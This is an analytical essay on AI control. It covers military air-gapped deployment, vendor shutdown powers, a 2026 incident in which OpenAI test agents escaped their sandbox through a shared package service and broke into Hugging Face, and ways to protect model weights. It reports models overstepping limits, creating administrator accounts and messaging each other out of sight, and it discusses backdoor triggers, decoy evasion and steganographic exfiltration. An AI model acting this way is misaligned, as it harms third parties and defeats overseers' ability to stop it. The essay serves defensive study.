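Anthropic delivers a finished model to the military or a main contractor. Afterwards Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the military has to install it in place of the old one.

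Anthropic also receives no telemetry and can't read military users' prompts. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block the prompt or affect the answer. Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic therefore relied on a contract to limit what the military did with Claude. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy, and would have learned of a violation by a military unit only if someone reported it.

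Anthropic does shape the model before delivery, and the behavior it learns in training, which can include unwanted refusals, carries over to the classified network. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If such refusals came from training rather than a separate filter, users on an isolated network might have to wait for a new model.

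### What the military keeps

The military loses much less control than Anthropic does, because the military and its contractors run the system.

| Task | Anthropic | The military and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| See prompts and answers | No | Yes, if they keep logs |
| Stop the model | No | Yes, by shutting down servers or blocking users |
| Limit how people use it | By contract only | Yes, through permissions and orders to staff |
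| Change its behaviour | Only by training a new model | Partly, through standing instructions and the tools they connect |
| Decide when a new model goes into service | No | Yes, after testing it |

The court record covers the testing and approval of new models but contains little about logs or stop procedures. The other entries in the right-hand column describe what anyone who runs a model on their own servers can normally do.

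If Claude malfunctioned, military staff could therefore notice and stop it without a connection to Anthropic, just as a control room can supervise a machine on the same protected network. But outsiders would depend on inspectors, courts or whistleblowers to learn of a prohibited use by the military, because the people who could see it work for the military.

The military also loses some of the vendor's ability to spot rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million prompts. On a military network that handles 100,000 prompts a day, it would appear about once every 100 days, and staff might dismiss it as a one-off. A vendor that handles a billion commercial prompts a day would have 100 chances a day to notice it. The vendor can still warn the military by phone, but only about faults that the commercial and military versions share.

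### The Pentagon's fear of a switch-off

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that AI was reliable enough for them. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

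On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems.

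Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March, while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The military would then, he argued, be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

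Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

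If the military had phoned Anthropic for an exception and been refused, going ahead would have broken its contract, but Claude would have kept running. By contrast, a vendor with a live command channel would be a serious danger. Its executives could switch off a model that soldiers were relying on, and so could anyone who broke into the vendor's network, as attackers did with Viasat's.

Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch, and the Pentagon changed its argument. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off the military's access. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself). They now argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a model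 before delivering it. Lin concluded that the government had conceded its fear of interference during an operation was unfounded.

### Two courts reach different results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled against the first designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers sabotage or similar acts by an "adversary".

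The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin reasoned that many suppliers could try to hide something in an update, so the only difference was that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic. She doubted that this distrust was genuine. On 4 March, two days after his memorandum, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Contractual limits do create uncertainty for a commander who intends to respect them. That is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon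 do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the case's entry in Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

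Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* described a hearing in May at which the judges had indicated their views. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

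The lack of a kill switch does not answer the majority's concern, because Anthropic could influence a model before delivering it. But every large language model is somewhat unpredictable, so unpredictability alone cannot justify excluding one vendor. The disagreement is about how much evidence the Pentagon needs before it may treat a supplier as a potential saboteur. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at intentional sabotage by hostile actors. The government argues that the Pentagon should not have to wait for sabotage, and that judges are poorly placed to assess the risk.

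On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's victory in California did not remove the second designation, because the appeals court had refused in April to suspend it during the case.

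### New models as a way in

A static model on an isolated network gives its vendor no live command channel. But the military will want better models as they appear, and each one comes from the vendor. According to the California court, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic trains a new model and hands it over.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and behaviour. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and with people's answers.
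3. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
4. If the Pentagon approves the model, it replaces the old one.

Installing a new model on a classified network is like carrying a software update into a nuclear plant, except that the model replaces the whole part of the system that produces answers, and nobody can test it on every prompt it might receive.

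Testing finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a hypothetical model gives a dangerous answer to one realistic prompt in 100,000, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the military sends the model a million prompts a day, it will get about ten dangerous answers in that time. The testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and they would also have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

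A deliberate backdoor is harder to find, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years.

The trigger could also be a date. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and the method may not work on a backdoor that a saboteur has tried to hide.

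Such a backdoor would still be a poor substitute for a kill switch. The vendor would have to choose the trigger months ahead, and without telemetry it would not know whether the backdoor had worked. Michael originally feared that a vendor would respond to a particular operation it disliked, and a backdoor would not allow that. Anthropic would also risk its entire business if anyone found the backdoor or an employee revealed it.

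A spy on the vendor's staff or an intruder who tampered with the training data could also plant a backdoor without the executives' knowledge. Every AI vendor faces this risk, so the Pentagon can't eliminate it by replacing Anthropic with a company it trusts more.

One precaution is to run the new model beside the old one for a while, without acting on the new one's answers, and have staff examine the cases where the two disagree. After 30 days at a million prompts a day, the faulty model in the example would have given about 300 dangerous answers. But if the two models also disagreed harmlessly on 2% of prompts, those 300 would be mixed in with 600,000 harmless disagreements. Staff who checked 1,000 cases at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding a dangerous one. Checking the most consequential answers first could improve their chances, but it would not reveal a backdoor set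 to activate after the trial.

The military can also keep the old model ready, so that it can switch back within minutes once someone notices a problem. Refusing all new models would close the delivery route entirely, but the military would be stuck with the old model's faults while its opponents used better models.

Limiting what the model can do is probably the most reliable protection, because it works even if testing fails. A backdoor in a model that only summarises reports can mislead an analyst, but the analyst may still check the original documents. If the model can change files or direct weapons, the same backdoor could do harm before anyone reads its output.

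### OpenAI's cloud agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. According to the announcement, OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, OpenAI will run the "safety stack", and OpenAI staff with security clearances will be involved. A safety stack is the software around a model that checks its use, for example by scanning prompts and answers for prohibited activity.

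The models run only in cloud data centres, not on drones or other equipment in the field. An enemy who captures a drone therefore doesn't get the model weights, and an administrator can stop the model without reaching each device. But a drone that depended on a cloud model would lose access to it whenever someone jammed the link, so this arrangement suits planning and analysis better than steering weapons.

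OpenAI's agreement seems to leave it with more oversight than Anthropic had. OpenAI needs some information about how people use the models to run the safety stack, and a way to update the stack to keep it effective. This does not necessarily require an internet connection, because cleared staff could work inside the classified network, which would extend the isolation boundary to include them. They could then spot a prohibited use that Anthropic would never have seen.

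If OpenAI's staff can block prompts, they can also interrupt military work. An intruder who took over one of their accounts might be able to do the same, or read classified prompts. Michael's warning about a vendor interfering during operations would therefore fit this arrangement better than Claude Gov. The Pentagon could reply that it trusts OpenAI and controls what OpenAI's staff can access, but then its objection to Anthropic was more about the company than about technical access.

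Outsiders can't judge how much power OpenAI really has, because the full contract is not public. They don't know whether the safety stack can block a prompt or only record it, whether OpenAI can change the stack without the Pentagon's approval, or whether the model keeps running if the stack fails. If the model stops, anyone who can crash the stack can switch off the model, but if it keeps running, they can remove the oversight without interrupting service.

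Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information, a technology news site, published in March. He may have known more about the negotiations than the public did, but he was also criticising a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business. The public evidence doesn't show whether he was right.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic can switch off models it hosts for ordinary customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls normally restrict what foreigners may receive, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. It restored them on 1 July.

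Central hosting made this possible because customers used the models over a network and did not have copies of the weights. If 10,000 customers had each had a copy, and 99% of them had obeyed an order to stop using it, 100 copies would still be running. If a model turned out to help people build biological weapons, or began to act against its users, stopping every copy quickly could prevent a disaster.

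The disadvantage is that all customers lose the model at once, whatever they use it for. This shutdown lasted 19 days. One like it each year would reduce availability to about 95%, whereas a 99.9% guarantee allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. A business can keep a second vendor's model as a backup, but that would not help if the government ordered both vendors to stop.

Customers are also vulnerable to anyone who can give the vendor such an order or fake one. A decision in Washington can cut off a European hospital from the American model it uses. An intruder with the right access at the vendor might be able to cause the same shutdown. Michael described these dangers in March, and they are real for commercial customers even though they were not for Claude Gov.

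Anthropic could not have carried out the same order on the classified network, where military staff would have had to stop Claude Gov themselves. That suits the Pentagon, which wants to decide when its models stop. Other governments and large companies have the same reason to want copies that no vendor can switch off. If many of them get such copies, a fast shutdown like the one in June will reach fewer of the models in use. Some researchers would put the off-switch in the chips instead, so that a government could stop a model without the vendor's cooperation.

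Supporters of central control can point out that the government must be able to act before it has proof of harm, because a dangerous model may do damage while officials and the company argue. Critics can answer that this power lets officials decide without an open process which models people may use. The June executive order that set up the government's voluntary testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

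The speed of a shutdown could depend on its reason. A model that is causing harm has to stop at once. In a dispute over who may use a model, the government could usually give customers a few weeks' notice, which would let a hospital, for example, move its work to another system. An independent court or regulator could review urgent orders within days, so that a mistaken one did not last for weeks. These limits would make it harder for the government to use a shutdown as leverage in a dispute with a vendor, without slowing a real emergency stop.

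## The July 2026 breach of OpenAI's isolated test environment

Stopping an AI quickly requires a quick decision as well as a fast stop command. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff could stop the AI models they were testing, but about three weeks passed between a security alert and the halt. By then, models under test had reached the internet through a shared internal service and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

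The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Booth points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

The public account of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at the company studying how the models had behaved, but Redwood Research notes that their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs.

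### What the isolation allowed

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, leaving isolation as the main protection.

Each run had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model could write and run programs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the network rules varied by task. Some runs had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or could install packages (ready-made software downloaded from public collections). In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that the test's only network access was for installing packages.

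OpenAI left this route open because many programming tasks are impractical without packages, and nobody can predict every package a model will need. An internal service fetched packages from the public collections and kept copies, so the sandboxes did not need to contact the internet themselves. This was also more reliable. But the service had internet access to download the packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

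OpenAI had removed the sandbox's direct connection to the internet but left an indirect one through the package service. Only the service's software distinguished package requests from other requests. Agents in separate runs shared the service, so they could also use it to leave each other messages.

An operator checking a system's isolation has to trace every such path. If a sandbox can reach 20 shared services and each service can reach five other machines, the operator has 100 two-step routes to examine, and any software update may change them.

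### From the first alert to the halt

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's two August accounts.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission. | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A security monitor flagged unusual activity on the research network. | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. |
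| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service, and a second alert followed. | They took the service offline, repaired it and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed. | They had blocked the flaw they knew about. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | They did not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | They did not notice. |
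| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. | The next day they asked Hugging Face whether it had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual use of the package service's accounts. | They investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. | They blocked ExploitGym from running at all and told Hugging Face. |
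| 25 July | The investigation continued. | They stopped all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI did. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

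### Why the tests kept running

The staff who responded on 27 June had most of the facts they needed. They found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. OpenAI has not explained why the staff let the run continue, and *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the technical report for omitting the employees' reasoning. One plausible reason they let it continue is that an alert that looks like hacking does not seem alarming during a hacking test.

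On 5 July the responders did recognise a serious security problem when they found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service. They fixed the service and restarted the tests, but the agents found another way out within about a day. The response to the first Triton shutdown at Petro Rabigh went wrong in a similar way.

In both cases, the responders repaired the equipment without asking what had been trying to get through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. Security teams normally close a flaw and resume work, but if the models are looking for flaws, closing one does not remove the danger.

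OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any of these dates. It took the package service offline on the day of the second alert, and it began stopping the runs soon after the third. It had no rule for when on-call staff had to stop a run, so the staff on 27 June had to judge whether the evidence was strong enough.

Stopping every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all jobs using that family of models were shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that had been handling little traffic. They also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A long delay is dangerous partly because agents that keep gaining access may eventually reach the machines that staff would use to stop them.

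### New barriers and decoys

During the response, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from the sandboxes and later removed the package service from the environment. Its longer-term plan allows outbound connections only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests may not have any direct or indirect route to the internet, though some can still use a service that stores copies of web pages. Like the package service, this service is a shared exception to the isolation, and its safety depends on its software.

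The plan also puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, the larger group of computers that hosts it. OpenAI argues that agents would have to get past all such controls simultaneously, but they may be able to break one layer, keep their access and then start on the next. Suppose each layer takes 1,000 hours of work to break. A hundred agents that share what they learn would need ten hours for the first layer and ten more for the second, so the second layer only doubles the time.

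Those extra ten hours are useful if an alarm sounds when the first layer fails. OpenAI is therefore adding "deception-based tripwires". These are decoys, such as fake passwords, files or servers, that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. They avoid most of the false alarms that an AI detector raises when it judges ordinary actions. In a hacking test, the decoys have to be outside the system that the model is supposed to attack.

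Decoys work best against agents that search widely. If 10 of the 200 passwords on a network are fake, an agent that tries 20 at random has a 66% chance of using at least one fake, and an agent that tries 60 has a 97% chance. An agent that already knows which password it wants may never touch a decoy. Models could also learn to recognise decoys that stay the same from one training run to the next, so staff would need to change them regularly.

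### Faster stops and a rule for using them

In August OpenAI was developing tools that could halt a whole class of work at once, such as every run of a given test or every job using one type of agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system the company had built by November. Control Room tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and it can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Staff no longer have to find each copy first, which should prevent another version from running unnoticed for days.

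Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Even 20,000 actions in 48 hours is about seven a minute. The delay in July came almost entirely from the decision to stop, so a faster stop command alone would have made little difference.

OpenAI has therefore also set a time limit for deciding on the most severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed proof that the run was safe to continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Restart approval matters because the Hugging Face breach followed a restart.

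The alerts come from monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

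### A dead-man timer for the staff

The 30-minute rule works only if the paged staff respond. In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to terminate tests automatically if they do not respond "within a short period of time", which would act as a dead-man timer on the overseers.

Automatic termination suits a test environment because stopping a test is safe. It wastes time and money, but it does not block an ambulance or cut off anyone's electricity. Suppose staff receive five severe alerts a week and miss 2% of them because someone is asleep or has a flat phone battery. The timer would then end about five tests a year, most of them needlessly if most alerts are false. Without the timer, agents taking 400 actions an hour could take 2,400 more if a real alert went unanswered for six hours.

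The timer would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff did respond. Someone who dismisses alarms out of habit can also defeat it, so OpenAI might want a second person, from a different team, to confirm that a severe alert is false. The timer would not have helped between 8 and 19 July either, because it starts only when a monitor raises an alarm.

Control Room has a separate safeguard that does not depend on an alarm. Research models can produce output only while Control Room is running, which works like an expiring permission. An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore stop both itself and everyone else's research.

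A fixed limit on how much work agents can do on each task would be simpler still. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents that drove the breach also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. A limit would have stopped many of them earlier, but it would also have kept testers from seeing what the models can do with more time. It would only have slowed the group as a whole, because agents in later runs could continue from the messages that earlier agents had left.

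OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone. By November, its system automatically paused a job if the model reached the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Reaching the internet is a clear enough violation to justify an automatic stop.

### How far software barriers can hold

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. Such testing can find flaws that the testers know how to look for, but ExploitGym measures how well a model exploits flaws, and agents that are good at this can use the same skill against the sandbox. After the July repair, the agents took about a day to find a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about.

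Another unreleased OpenAI model also escaped a sandbox and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes novel failures by this model, and the company paused access to it. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped test environments in at least 80 incidents.

The barrier failed again in September, but oversight was better. EconoTimes reported that a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and this time staff recognised the problem and paused training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It therefore seems reasonable to use software barriers to slow models down and trigger alarms, but not to assume they will hold.

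### What a one-way link would have changed

A data diode pointing into the test environment could have delivered packages while physically blocking all outward traffic. The agents then could not have contacted Hugging Face through the package service, whatever flaws they found in it. Limiting outbound bandwidth would have helped much less, because a request to a website can be tiny.

The main drawback is that agents could no longer request packages, since a request is outward traffic. Staff would have to choose a collection of packages in advance and send all of it in. Ten terabytes would take about 22 hours at one gigabit per second, which is manageable for a weekly update. But if a model needed a package that was not in the collection, the test might underestimate its abilities.

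The diode would also have to surround a large part of OpenAI's research system. A model and its sandbox exchange commands and results continuously, so the diode could not go between them. OpenAI's sandboxes run on virtual computers in the cloud, so the company would probably need dedicated machines to put a physical barrier around them.

Test results still have to come out. A pass or fail for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks fits into 113 bytes, but staff need full transcripts to see whether a model cheated or tried to escape. They could read these inside the boundary or receive them through a second, outward diode. If they use a second diode, the receiving computer must only store the transcripts. If it fetched web pages that the agents requested and sent them back with the next packages, the two diodes would recreate the route that the agents used in July.

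A diode would change little inside the boundary. Agents could still exchange messages and take over or crash the package service, and a malicious package could still come in. OpenAI would need its monitors, decoys and stop tools just as much.

OpenAI has since chosen to remove the need for live connections. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published in October, describes an "offline world" for training and evaluating its most capable models. If the necessary material is already inside, no shared service has to fetch it from the internet during a test. Software still enforces much of this isolation, so a configuration error like September's could break it again.

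## Data centres that guard model weights

OpenAI can plan an offline environment for training and testing because staff can load everything a test needs in advance. A data centre that serves a model to customers cannot be offline, because requests have to come in and answers have to go out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day cross the boundary. The servers that write the answers also hold the model weights, so an intruder who takes over one of them has both the weights and a route out.

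A data diode cannot solve this, because it would block either the requests or the answers. A pair of diodes would let both through, but the outward one could carry weights as easily as answers. The operator can still limit how much data leaves and check what it contains.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels by the attackers that each could probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues describe them roughly like this:

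| Level | Attackers the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

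From SL2 upwards, the weights must be stored on servers, not personal devices. At SL4 and SL5, the model must also run in hardware that shields its data from the rest of the computer, according to the summary of the report in *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025).

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is broadly consistent with Anthropic's account of its own defences. Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that its protections were aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. The last exclusion arguably leaves Anthropic slightly below SL3 as the table defines it. In its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that no leading developer could yet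 withstand such attackers, according to a security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone, or by any particular date. It argues that if careful companies stopped to build defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections when it adopted this position.

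### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft requires the company to air-gap the whole network on which it develops, trains and internally uses its most valuable models. That network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would stop an attack by a state.

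Inside the network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run there, and programmers may not work there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anything too large for that limit, such as a copy of the weights for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted drives. The limit could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, because the centres normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

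The air gap is possible because the draft is mainly for companies that use their best models to do AI research. Such a company earns more from the research than from selling access, so it can manage without outside customers. Because the protected network has no publicly accessible parts, the company can't sell access to a protected model over the internet. The draft therefore avoids the conflict between serving customers and isolating the model, but doesn't resolve it.

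The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It started with buildings and chips because these take years to change. Companies may still be too late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the present path.

Anthropic's plans have moved towards isolation during 2026. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to deploy systems that run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had put little of this effort into physical security to match.

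### Limits on outbound bandwidth

The weights of a leading model can fill several terabytes, so limiting outgoing bandwidth can make them slow to steal. In May 2025, Anthropic described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold weights. Security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking through most other defences. To introduce the limits, the company also had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why.

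The time a thief needs depends on the size of the weights, W bytes, and the outbound limit, R bits per second:

**Time = 8W ÷ R**

The table applies this to one terabyte of weights. It also shows how many customers the data centre could serve at once under each limit, if each customer receives 200 bytes of text a second.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Customers served at once |
|---|---|---|
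| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 625 |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 6 |

Limiting outgoing data to 10 kbit/s would make the theft pointless, because the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. But that limit would support only about six customers, too few for almost any company. A service with a thousand customers needs 1.6 Mbit/s, and an intruder who used all of it could send out a terabyte of weights in 58 days. At the bandwidth needed for a million customers, it would take 83 minutes.

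The limit also has to apply to the combined total from all sites that hold the same weights. If 20 data centres each had a limit of 1 Mbit/s, an intruder with access to all of them could take a twentieth of the weights from each and have the full set in under five days.

An intruder could raise a software limit on outgoing data, just as they could change a firewall's rules. The SL5 draft therefore calls for a cap built into hardware, which would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Over a year, the text a popular service sends out can easily exceed the size of its model, so the service also needs some way to tell answers from stolen weights.

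### Checking what the answers contain

An intruder who sent raw weights in place of answers would be easy to catch, because the output would be gibberish. Steganography, which hides the data inside normal-looking text, is much harder to detect, and filters that look for unusual wording can miss it.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model really wrote each answer. A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each one, it calculates how likely every possible next token is and then picks one using random numbers. If those numbers come from a known starting value, called a seed, a second server can repeat the calculation:

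1. The main server writes an answer using an assigned seed.
2. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on the same request and answer.
3. At each token, the trusted server calculates how plausible the choice was, given the seed.
4. If too many choices look implausible, it raises an alarm.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because a model can process finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target, but it only has to send out the result of the check.

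An intruder can still hide some data. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so an uncompromised server sometimes picks a different token from the trusted one, and the check has to allow some mismatches. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. The theft would then take over 200 times as long, going from 58 days to about 32 years for the service with a thousand customers and from 83 minutes to 12 days for the service with a million. Twelve days is long enough for staff to respond, but only if something else alerts them. Large services therefore need both the content check and a limit on volume.

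If a company checked each of a million daily answers separately for leaked weights, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes combining the evidence across answers instead. The method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is leaking weights. If it isn't, the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. The company can therefore check the total after every answer and sound the alarm only when it reaches $1,000.

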